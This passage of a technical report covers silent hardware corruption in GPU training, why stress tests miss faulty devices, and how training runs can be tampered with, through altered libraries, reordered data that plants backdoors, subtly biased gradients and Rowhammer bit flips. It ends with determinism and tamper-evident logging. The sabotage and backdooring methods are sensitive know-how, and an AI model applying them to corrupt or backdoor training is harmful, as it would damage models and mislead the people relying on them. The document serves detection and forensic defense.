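One of the matrix-multiplication faults produced errors at regular intervals in both directions across an output of 768 by 2,048 numbers, mostly as four wrong numbers in a row. A GPU divides a large multiplication into tiles and distributes them among its execution units, so a single bad unit produces errors in a repeating pattern. The researchers added an instruction to record which unit had computed each wrong number, and it was always unit 94. That unit's matrix hardware gave wrong results, but its ordinary cores computed correctly from the same inputs. The link to one physical unit is stronger evidence of a hardware fault than the regular pattern, which a software indexing bug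 could also produce.

A simulation by NVIDIA and Duke University supports the idea that hardware faults produce regular patterns of errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated the circuit design of a data-center GPU, reduced to two of its processor blocks, running 63 small test programs with wires stuck at 0 or 1. The simulations took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. Wrong values often recurred every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, depending on which part of the chip was faulty.

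In the simulation, about 51% of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers and only 1% were NaN or infinity. Software that checks only for NaN and infinity would therefore miss nearly all the wrong values, though it might miss a smaller share of the faults, since one fault can corrupt many values. The zeros came mostly from faults in control logic, which can make the GPU skip whole calculations and leave the output memory unchanged. That memory started out as zeros in the simulation, but in a real run it might hold old data, and a skipped calculation would then leave plausible but outdated numbers.

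Fewer than 40% of the corrupted values had just one wrong bit, compared with 72–98% in a study of ordinary processors that Tung and colleagues cite. Exponent bits flipped least often. Experiments that flip a single chosen bit, such as those by Altenbernd and colleagues, therefore simplify how real faults behave.

The simulation models stuck wires, which give the same wrong answer every time the same input arrives, but many of ByteDance's GPUs produced errors only intermittently. Slow signals would fit those errors better, but commercial simulators generally cannot model them. Tung and colleagues argue that errors from slow signals would spread along the same paths as errors from stuck wires and look similar in the output.

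### Where the two ByteDance studies disagree

Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source because it is protected by ECC, but ECC missed the memory fault that Lei and colleagues found. ECC protection is therefore a weaker reason to rule memory out, although Lei and colleagues' case does not show that any of Zheng and colleagues' 23 GPUs had a memory fault. Chance could also explain why only Lei and colleagues found one. If the two samples do not overlap and exactly one of the 31 devices had such a fault, that device would be among Lei and colleagues' eight about a quarter of the time.

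The disagreement about arithmetic units is based on even fewer devices. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ordinary cores fail more often than tensor cores, and suggest that high-precision circuits are larger, so they have more places for a defect. But they compared the units on only four GPUs, two of which also had faulty tensor cores. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a matrix unit multiplying bfloat16 numbers, an operation that all four of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs performed correctly. Lei and colleagues do not report which unit was at fault in most of their other machines, and a fault in attention could be in either type of unit.

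The hardware may also differ, since Zheng and colleagues use NVIDIA's names for the units, while the instruction that failed on unit 94 has an AMD-style name. Screening could have affected which faults appear in the samples too. Common stress tests run matrix multiplications for hours, so they may catch GPUs with bad matrix units before deployment but miss those with faults elsewhere.

### Why stress tests miss these devices

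A stress test finds a defect only if it uses the faulty circuit in a way that reveals the fault, and most programs do this for only a small part of a chip. Tung and colleagues found that the inputs of one representative test program could reach only 1,507 of 6,925 possible fault locations. A defect at any of the other 78% would not have changed the program's result.

Testing every possible input is infeasible. Two float32 numbers can form 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, pairs. A single multiplier that handled 1.5 billion pairs a second would need about 390 years to try them all at one temperature and voltage.

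Detecting rare errors also takes many test runs. If a test reveals a fault with probability *p* each time it runs, the probability that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of catching the fault requires about 3/*p* runs. For the GPU whose nanoGPT loss diverged once in 50 runs, that is 150 runs. A fault that shows once in 100 million runs requires 300 million, which would take three and a half days even if each run lasted only a millisecond.

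Some defects appear only under a large workload. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, found a server that made no errors when it trained a model with layers 1,024 numbers wide but made errors at a width of 2,048. The server that produced NaN at a width of 6,144 despite gradient caps made no errors on their standard model, which was 2,304 wide. Pei and colleagues suggest that small models may not use the faulty circuits or may not load the chip heavily enough to trigger the fault. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the two servers with the most errors made especially many in the first few steps, perhaps because starting a run puts more load on the system.

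### How many faulty GPUs the tests catch

Published detection rates range from 20% to 70%, but they are for different groups of devices. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the 70% figure for NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), a suite of offline tests. GPU-Burn keeps a GPU busy with matrix multiplications. PEPPA-X searches for inputs that make a program especially vulnerable to errors.

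| Source | Test | Share caught | Devices counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | EUD | 70% | Not stated |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X | 37.5% | Not stated; fits 15 of 40 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | Not stated; fits 12 of 40 |
| Lei and colleagues | Vendor's diagnostics | 25% | 2 of 8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn | 20% | Not stated; fits 8 of 40 |

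Zheng and colleagues' diagnosis system had found 40 defective GPUs in production, and all three of their percentages are consistent with a total of 40. If those were the GPUs counted, the comparison favors their system, which would automatically score 100% because any defective GPU it missed would not be in the list.

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap between their 25% detection rate and the earlier 70% to screening. Their eight machines had passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster, so the faults that were easiest to detect were already gone. For example, if tests catch 70 of 100 defective GPUs, and the same tests later catch seven or eight of the 30 that enter the cluster, the detection rate is 70% among all defective GPUs but about 25% among those in the cluster. With only eight machines, however, the 95% confidence interval around Lei and colleagues' figure runs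 from about 3% to 65%.

The lower figures are the better guide for someone investigating a training run, because the suspect GPUs have usually passed these tests before. Kambli similarly warns customers of the cloud company Crusoe, in *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, that passing one of NVIDIA's standard diagnostics does not rule out SDC.

The tests are also slow and can interfere with training. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the source of one fault that depended on the data type, and several days to identify two machines with defective CUDA cores. In another case, EUD removed a limit that engineers had set on the GPUs' clock frequency, and training slowed down.

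### Testing a whole fleet

A GPU can develop a fault after it passes its first tests, so large operators test repeatedly. The cloud provider that lent Ma and colleagues their servers tests each one when it is installed and again whenever a customer returns it. The tests include a short language-model training run with known correct results. But the provider cannot test a server while a customer is using it, and a large training run can keep a server in use for months.

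Fleetscanner and Ripple are two of the three methods Meta uses to find faulty hardware across its data centers. Fleetscanner runs targeted tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance, and it covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A machine could therefore go without a Fleetscanner test for almost all of the 54 days of training that Meta reported for Llama 3. Ripple runs tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days, but each test lasts only milliseconds to seconds, so it is unlikely to reveal a fault that needs millions of repetitions to appear.

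Meta's third method, Hardware Sentinel, runs no tests. Instead, it analyzes software exceptions across the fleet to find processor cores linked to unusual failures. Meta reports that it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to GPUs, it caught only 17.5% of the defective ones, fewer than any of the offline tests. The method depends on failures that leave a trace in the logs, and Zheng and colleagues write that it is already too late by the time a GPU's logs show anything abnormal.

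## How a training run can be tampered with

There is much less public evidence of tampering than of faulty hardware. It consists of one piece of malware that falsified scientific calculations about twenty years ago, one insider case at ByteDance whose extent is still disputed, and laboratory attacks on small models. No public report establishes that a state or an outside attacker has silently corrupted the training of an AI model.

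### Degrading a model and subverting it

An attacker may try to degrade a model, which means making it worse or making its training slower and more expensive. They may also try to subvert it, which means making it behave as they choose. For example, they could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger in the input, in a model that otherwise works normally.

Degrading a model is easier than planting a backdoor in it because the attacker doesn't need to control exactly what the errors do. Hardware faults also degrade models, so poor performance alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone meant to damage the model. A random fault is very unlikely to make a model respond to one specific phrase, so a working backdoor is much better evidence of intent. A backdoor is also harder to find, since the loss and test scores can stay normal. In the real cases below, the alleged aim was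 to spoil results or stop work. Only the laboratory attacks planted new behavior in a model.

### fast16

The clearest case of deliberate numerical corruption is malware from 2005 that made engineering programs, not AI systems, compute wrong results. The security company SentinelOne described it in *fast16* (2026). The malware's main component was a driver, a program that runs inside the operating system. The driver loaded when Windows started, watched for programs built with Intel's compiler and altered their code in memory as the computer read them from disk. It left the stored program files unchanged, so comparing them with the originals on an uninfected computer would not have revealed the tampering.

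The driver had 101 rules, each of which looked for a particular sequence of bytes in the program. Most of the code it inserted redirected the program's flow, but one longer block used floating-point code to scale the values in three arrays. SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for the same byte patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more, and these were tools for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, a structural-engineering package, and MOHID, which models the movement of water.

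Symantec's later analysis, *Fast16*, confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified AUTODYN, which also simulates explosions, as another. The tampering began only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Symantec concludes that the material was uranium, which reaches that density only when an implosion compresses it. One of the three tampering methods then reduced the reported stress linearly as density rose, so that it would be about 90% of the true value at a density of 33 and 1% at 60.

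Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, found the same design. The code waited until a quantity in the simulation had grown to five times a starting value. It then replaced the real results with a fixed curve that began at the true values, fell in a straight line and ended flat. Routine test runs would have looked correct. Some hardware defects also appear only with certain inputs, but a defective circuit is unlikely to affect only one kind of experiment.

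A scientist who doubted a result might repeat the simulation on another computer. The malware copied itself to other machines on the local network, which SentinelOne interprets as a way to make the second computer give the same wrong answer. Two machines that share a network and its software can therefore agree and both be wrong. The malware did not spread beyond that network or install itself on machines that had any of 18 security products.

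The users may still have noticed something. Symantec sorted the rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software, and a group for an older version seems to have been added after one for a newer version. Perhaps the users went back to the old version when the new one gave strange results, and the attackers then wrote rules for it. This explanation assumes the groups are in chronological order, and Symantec does not know how the users reacted.

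SentinelOne does not say who built fast16. The best clue comes from US National Security Agency (NSA) files that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. One file lists drivers that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, so that they could avoid clashing with other hacking operations. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about the driver and did not want its operators to worry about it. This is consistent with an American or allied tool but does not prove who wrote it. Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright names Iran's nuclear weapons program as the likely target but does not exclude North Korea or Syria.

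In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy praises SentinelOne's technical work and treats fast16's American origin as a fact, but disagrees with SentinelOne about dates and motives. SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Antiy objects that Stuxnet only became public in 2010 and that its first known attack came in 2008. Symantec's estimate that fast16 preceded Stuxnet's first activity by about two years supports Antiy on this point.

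Antiy also argues that SentinelOne timed its report to intimidate Iran during a period of high tension. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly the report's date and SentinelOne's ties to the US government, and the argument has no bearing on what the code does. Antiy seems to be wrong about the size of the changes the code makes. It describes changes in the fifth or sixth significant digit that build up over time, whereas Symantec found reductions that could exceed 90%.

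### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern in its commercial technology team. According to ifeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company told its staff in November 2024 that Tian had written and altered code in June and July to attack the team's training jobs, out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance then sued Tian for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

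Rumors claimed that the attack had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost more than ten million dollars. Yang (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* that ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. The company said the attack had harmed only the team's research projects, not the company's products or main large models.

ByteDance insiders told ifeng that Tian at first denied everything and blamed another intern. In an October 2026 podcast, he admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, using a program GPT wrote for him. He said that this intern had been stopping other people's jobs and that the team's managers had done nothing about it. He said his response was wrong, but he rejected the word "poisoning" and denied touching anyone else's experiments.

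Within a day, former colleagues published a long reply, which five people signed, according to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024, starting with a small image-generation project and moving on to Goku, a video model. They say that files in Tian's personal directory contained code that moved the model's parameters in the wrong direction, showed normal readings while the real updates were too large, and made the order of the training data impossible to reproduce.

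Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which follows the colleagues' account, describes failures that looked like bad hardware. It reports that about one machine in a hundred would suddenly produce exploding values, then pass every test when engineers ran it alone. Interruptions went from every two or three days to every two or three hours. In the earlier project, the lead researcher spent weeks adjusting optimizer settings and suspected the shared storage. Training recovered only after he downloaded a fresh copy of the text encoder and locked its permissions.

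On 30 July an engineer examining a machine that kept failing found that someone had altered the data-loading code in its copy of PyTorch, the library that ran the training. Apart from the machine's regular users, only Tian appeared in its login records, and he reportedly said he had logged in to study the code. He had also been attending the daily debugging meetings, so he could have known what the engineers planned to check next.

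If this account is accurate, the altered library is good evidence that somebody tampered with the run. The login record is weaker evidence of who did it, because it shows access to the machine but not who edited the library. The files in Tian's directory would be the most direct link, but no outside examiner has reported checking the originals. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of three of the named witnesses, which supports their identities more than their technical claims. Tian had not answered the new allegations by mid-October.

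Of the two accounts, only the former colleagues' describes silent corruption. Stopping a colleague's job wastes time, but anyone can see that the job has stopped, and its last checkpoint is still good.

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit his wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. The award does not establish which account of the sabotage is right.

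Another Beijing case ended differently. According to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), an engineer surnamed Wang entered a command in September 2024 that deleted another department's models and training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost the appeal in June 2026. The cases differ in several ways, but deletion is easier to prove because the files are missing and the command can be traced to a particular computer. Nobody has to show that months of odd training failures had a human cause.

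### Changed code and libraries

Of the four routes discussed here, only changing the software appears in a real case of alleged sabotage of AI training. An attacker needs write access to the training machines, or a way to slip a change into code that those machines will install.

An outsider can get that second kind of access by attacking a supplier. In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, used it to steal the publishing credentials for LiteLLM, a widely used AI library, and released two malicious versions of the library. Tencent's *The LiteLLM poisoning incident with 480 million downloads* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started on an affected machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. Training code is mostly written in Python, so a similar attack could reach a training run, although this one is not known to have corrupted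 any.

Comparing a file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its exact bits) with that of the official release will reveal whether the file was altered. File dates are much less reliable. fast16 copied the dates of Windows system files onto its own files, and Tian's former colleagues allege that the altered libraries at ByteDance kept their old modification times. Fingerprints of stored files don't reveal changes made only in memory, which is how fast16 altered its targets. In such cases, investigators have to look for the program that makes the change, or compare the code in memory with what should be there.

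### Reordered training data

In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can harm a model by reordering its training data, without changing any of the examples. Each batch represents the data imperfectly, which introduces an error into the gradient, but these errors largely cancel when the batches come in random order. Suppose that 500 batches each push a parameter one unit too far up and another 500 each push it one unit too far down. The parameter will typically stray a few tens of units from its proper course if the order is random, but 500 units if all the upward batches come first.

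In experiments on small image and text classifiers, a single pass through badly ordered data could slow learning or wipe out earlier progress. The researchers could also plant a backdoor by choosing the order of the data. They did not need to see the victim model's parameters because they could choose the order using a substitute model of their own.

To reorder the batches, an attacker needs control of the software that decides which batch comes next. Checks on the dataset won't detect this, since every example is intact. But engineers who know the random seed (the starting number that determines the shuffle) and have a log of the batches can work out the correct order and compare it with the log. The alleged change to the data loader at ByteDance would have made that comparison impossible, which is suspicious in a run that was supposed to be repeatable.

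The attack is probably harder against a large language model. Each step averages over a very large batch, which leaves less variation between batches for an attacker to exploit. The 2021 experiments did not test models of that size.

### Slightly biased gradients

A participant in distributed training can also send false gradients. Defenses against this usually look for outliers, so in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg evaded the defenses they tested by keeping each false gradient within the normal spread of the honest ones. They cut the accuracy of a small image classifier by 50% while controlling about 20% of the participants. They also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy.

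A single participant has much less influence if its gradients have to look normal. Suppose a run has 100 replicas, and σ is the typical spread of one gradient element between them. If one replica adds a constant bias of 0.2σ, the average shifts by 0.002σ, which is 50 times smaller than the average's random variation of about σ/√100 = 0.1σ. The accumulated bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows with the square root of that number, so the two become equal after 50² = 2,500 steps. The real effect should be smaller, because the other replicas' gradients tend to move a parameter back once it has drifted off course.

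The biased replica is easier to spot when its gradients are examined separately. Averaging over 400 steps reduces the noise in the biased gradient element to σ/√400 = 0.05σ, a quarter of the bias. In a model with billions of parameters, untampered replicas will also show some deviations that large by chance, so an investigator would look for a replica that deviates on far more parameters than the others. This works only if the system records something about each replica's gradient before the all-reduce, because only the sum remains afterward.

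An attacker who wants to bias the gradients must control the code or machines of at least one replica. Inside one company's cluster, someone with that access could often do more damage by changing the shared training code. Biased gradients are a more plausible threat when several organizations train a model together and each runs its own machines.

### Bit flips from another program on the GPU

Rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in the next row because the cells sit so close together. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar at the University of Toronto produced such flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. Flipping a single exponent bit in a stored image classifier cut its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

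They attacked finished models, not training runs. Their program had to run on the same GPU as the victim's, which can happen when a cloud provider divides GPUs between customers. Large training runs normally don't share machines with other customers, so the attacker would first have to get a program onto one of those machines.

NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC. An attempt to flip bits would then raise the number of corrected errors, and the attacker's program might appear in the machine's process records. With ECC off, the flipped bit itself would look the same as one caused by a cosmic ray. But flipping bits is a poor way to do silent damage, because the exponent flips that ruin a model outright would probably also cause NaN or an obvious jump in the loss.

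### Would states sabotage each other's training runs?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it gain decisive control, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the mildest form of sabotage they describe, insiders covertly tamper with data or model weights, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that fails, states could move on to open cyberattacks and eventually to physical strikes on data centers.

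Critics reply that covert acts of this kind are hard to attribute and may not deter anyone. A government changes course under threat only if it knows that someone is attacking its project and expects more attacks if it continues. If the damage looks like bad luck, the government has no reason to suspect an attack or expect another. The first public analysis of fast16, for example, came more than two decades after its creation. The target may have lost years to false results, but if the scientists blamed their software, the sabotage could have delayed them without deterring them.

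Defenders of the proposal could answer that deterrence works as long as governments know their rivals are capable of sabotage, even if victims don't notice each attack. Antiy interprets the publication of fast16 this way, as a display of American power aimed at Iran. Disclosure could have that effect even if Antiy is wrong about the motive. But a government can't identify which of its failures were sabotage just by knowing that sabotage is possible.

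A cluster of 10,000 GPUs is likely to have a silent hardware error every week or two, even when no one is attacking it. A government that expects sabotage could mistake one of these errors for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

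## Making the run repeatable and keeping records

The most direct way to expose a wrong number, whether it came from a defective chip or an attacker, is to compute it again and compare the results. This works only if healthy machines give the same bits every time, a property called bitwise determinism. Most training software lacks it by default, and engineers can't add it to a run that has already happened.

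### Why the order of additions matters

Changing the order of additions usually alters only the last digits of a sum, but the whole answer can also be lost to rounding. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repeatable attention calculations, gives an example with 10⁸, 10⁻⁶ and −10⁸. Near 10⁸, neighboring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ rounds back to 10⁸, and adding −10⁸ leaves 0. Adding 10⁸ and −10⁸ first gives the correct result, 10⁻⁶.

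The order of operations changes only where software lets it depend on things such as timing, the state of the network or the number of GPUs. Parallel hardware alone does not change it. A test in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits each time.

### Fixing the order

When several execution units contribute to one sum, their timing can change the result. The fastest method lets each unit add its share as soon as it finishes, so the order varies from run to run. This happens mostly in the backward pass of attention and in scatter-add, which adds values into computed positions. Zheng and colleagues found that the results of a scatter-add varied by up to about 0.003 on either side of their mean. To prevent this, they make the units add in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese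 language model, instead gives each unit its own buffer and then adds up the buffers in a fixed order.

The software may also switch kernels. GPU libraries offer several kernels for the same multiplication, and some libraries time them and pick the fastest. A small change in timing can lead to a different choice, and the new kernel may add the numbers in a different order. ByteDance's engineers switch off this automatic selection and turn on every deterministic setting in PyTorch and the libraries beneath it.

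Between machines, the order of addition depends on the communication library, usually NVIDIA's NCCL. It can add four replicas' gradients in a ring, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*, or in a tree, as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When a network card fails or slows down, NCCL may change the pattern or the number of parallel channels. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on five network layouts, and the losses differed by several thousandths within 100 steps. They fix the algorithm and the number of channels, and they record the order of communication so that a replay can use the same order.

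*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of ByteDance's debugging system, describes what can happen without such controls. Engineers spent three days on a loss drift that appeared on only one type of machine. The drift came from NCCL building a different addition tree on those machines, not from a fault.

Mixture-of-experts layers also make runs harder to repeat, because tokens from many GPUs arrive at an expert in varying order, which changes the order in which the expert's gradients are added. A rounding difference can also change a close routing decision and send a token to another expert, which turns a tiny change into a large one. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the routing kernels to process tokens in a fixed order and also fixed the order in which GPUs send them.

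A change in the number of GPUs is the hardest to neutralize because it changes how the work is divided. When Zheng and colleagues ran one job on 64 and on 128 healthy GPUs, the difference in loss was larger than the one a faulty GPU had caused. In their replays, they therefore divide the model the same way and vary only the number of replicas.

Low-precision formats make this problem worse. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's next-token predictions when it was split over two GPUs and over four. 18 times as many predictions changed with a 4-bit format as with bfloat16.

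### Random choices that repeat

Training also uses deliberate randomness, for example to shuffle the data, and deterministic training keeps it. Zheng and colleagues record the random sequences or regenerate them from their seeds, so the choices are repeatable but no less random for the model. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, notes that fixed seeds add little overhead but do not make a run bitwise deterministic, because seeds don't control the order of additions.

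A replay that starts in the middle of a run needs more than the original seed. Zhou and colleagues also restore each GPU's random-number state, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the step counters. In one of their cases, a naming conflict set the optimizer's step counter to zero on restart, and the resumed run diverged immediately. Adam uses that counter in its bias correction, so with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a reset late in training would make the next update about 2.2 times too large (10/√20).

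### Differences that settings do not remove

Deterministic settings cover the standard libraries but not necessarily a team's own kernels. AMD found that its deterministic mode didn't cover the custom kernels in its version of DeepSeek-V4, two of which broke repeatability in the backward pass. Engineers should therefore run the same steps twice on healthy machines before the main run and check that the results match bit for bit.

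Some of the remaining differences come from real bugs. In one ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs, a kernel had a race condition, meaning its result depended on which of two operations reached the same memory first. The race condition occasionally corrupted a few rows of a gradient, and experts spent five days looking for the cause without finding it. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave such timing effects uncontrolled, because correct code should give the same result whatever the timing. Once engineers have fixed the known harmless sources of variation, any remaining difference is evidence of a bug or a hardware fault.

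### What repeatability costs

At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues measured a step-time difference of less than 0.01%, which would add less than eight minutes to a 54-day run. Debugging time fell by 70%, but they do not say how many cases that figure covers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no number.

Other published overheads are much higher. Rhyner and colleagues collected several, including those of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that keeps results the same no matter how many GPUs share a matrix. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose training produces bit-identical results on different kinds of hardware.

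| System | Change that leaves the result identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's training system (Zheng and colleagues) | Another run on the same setup | Under 0.01% of step time |
| Megatron Core (Rhyner and colleagues) | Another run on the same setup | 2% |
| FlashAttention-3, a common attention kernel (Qiang and colleagues) | Another run on the same setup | Up to 37.9% lower throughput in attention's backward pass |
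| *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* | A different tensor-parallel split | 22–63% |
| CertiSum, for 4-bit training (Rhyner and colleagues) | A different layout or GPU vendor | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs |
| *OPEN-1B* | A different type of hardware | 5.2–6.8 times the running time |

The methods differ in overhead mainly because they guarantee different things. To repeat a run on the same setup, engineers only have to keep the order of operations from changing. To get the same result from a different layout, they need an order that works for every layout. A fixed order isn't enough across vendors, because their chips round some intermediate results differently, so CertiSum computes sums exactly where ordinary arithmetic might round. An investigator who replays a run on the original cluster needs only the same-setup guarantee,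 which has the least overhead. The others matter mostly to outsiders who want to check a run on their own machines.

The 37.9% figure also covers only one operation, in which execution units must take turns adding their results. A 37.9% drop in throughput makes that operation take 1.61 times as long. If it normally takes 10% of a step, the whole step takes about 6% longer. Qiang and colleagues made the operation up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the work, and they report that repeatability slows the rest of a transformer only slightly. ByteDance researchers co-wrote the paper, so the company's own kernels may already use similar methods.

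Zhou and colleagues, who also include ByteDance engineers, say full determinism adds too much overhead for production. This need not contradict the 0.01% figure, because they mean control over every thread and across mixed generations of hardware. They use controls close to those on Zheng and colleagues' list and describe them as lightweight. The 0.01% may still leave out the performance lost when a network card fails. NCCL can't adapt to the failure with a fixed number of channels, and an average over normal steps would not include that loss.

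AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation but not for production runs, because it turns off several optimizations. But switching it on only after a run has gone wrong changes the arithmetic, so a replay can no longer reproduce the original bits. Investigators could compare replays with one another but not with the faulty run. Zheng and colleagues therefore leave their deterministic settings on throughout. Even at Megatron Core's 2% slowdown, a 54-day run would take only about 26 hours longer, a delay worth accepting to avoid searches that last days.

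### Records to keep

An exact replay requires the original inputs and settings, and an investigator who suspects tampering also needs to know who could have changed them. Engineers have to start collecting most of this information before the run begins.

| Record | What to store | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | The examples in every batch, the shuffle seed and the loader's position | Instability from bad data, loader bugs, deliberate reordering |
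| Random-number state | The state of every generator at each checkpoint | Whether a difference comes from chance alone |
| Code and libraries | Fingerprints of source code, installed libraries and compiled kernels, plus all settings | Bugs that arrived with an update, altered files |
| Drivers and firmware | Versions on each machine and dates of changes | Errors limited to machines with one version |
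| Placement of work | The serial number of the GPU that held each part of the model and data, step by step | Hardware faults |
| Communication order | Algorithm, channel count and order of messages | Harmless rounding differences after a network fault |
| Checkpoint fingerprints | A cryptographic hash of each checkpoint | Changes to a saved model |
| Access and changes | Logins, commands, file changes and approvals | Tampering, and who had the opportunity |

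The data record should list both the seed and the batches the model actually received, because reordering shows up only when the two are compared. It also helps if the order stays the same when the cluster size changes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that delivers identical batches for any number of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays the same.

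The replay itself requires version records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from repeated runs of trained models when the GPU model, software versions, number format and tensor-parallel split were the same. According to Zhou and colleagues, identical results from NVIDIA's matrix library also require the same number of execution units on the chip.

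Placement records should identify GPUs by serial number because a job's internal GPU numbers can refer to different hardware after a restart. If errors follow one physical GPU when it moves to a different position in the job, the hardware is the likely cause. If they stay with the same part of the model on different GPUs, a software bug or an altered file is more likely.

One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 4.9 terabytes (405 billion × 12 bytes) with the parameters and both of Adam's running averages in float32. Teams will probably delete many checkpoints to save space, but they can keep a hash of each, which typically takes 32 bytes. If a deterministic replay from an older checkpoint reaches the same hash, the original run had exactly the same numbers at that point. *OPEN-1B* provides a hash for every training step, though hashing that often would take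 more computation for a much larger model.

The type of fingerprint matters when tampering is possible. Zhou and colleagues combine all the 4-byte words of a block with XOR, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of words have a 1 in that position. This is fast and catches any single flipped bit. But the result stays the same if two rows are swapped or the same bit is flipped in two words, so an attacker could easily hide a change. A cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Neither type can detect numbers that were already wrong when the fingerprint was computed.

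### Protecting the logs

Anyone who can change the training code can do whatever the job's account can do, which includes reading the data, loading libraries and writing files. If that account can also edit the logs, an attacker can alter the run and erase the evidence. A malicious library runs with the same permissions, so the attack doesn't require anyone inside the company.

The logs should therefore go straight to a separate system where the training account can add entries but not change or delete them. The people who administer that system should not also administer the training system, or one insider could control both. Records of logins and file changes should come from the operating system or the cluster's management software, because altered training code can report false values, as Tian's former colleagues allege happened at ByteDance.

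Hashes can also reveal later edits. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own text and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *entry*ₜ)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. If someone outside the training team regularly saves a copy of the latest hash, an attacker can't rewrite the entries before it without causing a mismatch.

None of this stops an attacker from writing a false entry, but a replay can test entries about the computation. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system that checks sealed records of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. In a small test, the system rejected all four forged records and accepted all five honest ones. A replay cannot verify who logged in, so access logs depend entirely on the security of the system that stores them.

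### Comparing runs that are not repeatable

Some exact comparisons are possible even when a run is not deterministic. File fingerprints and batch lists should match their references, and all replicas should normally hold identical parameters after each step. An investigator can also run a single operation known to be repeatable, such as an ordinary matrix multiplication, on both the suspect GPU and a healthy one and compare the results.

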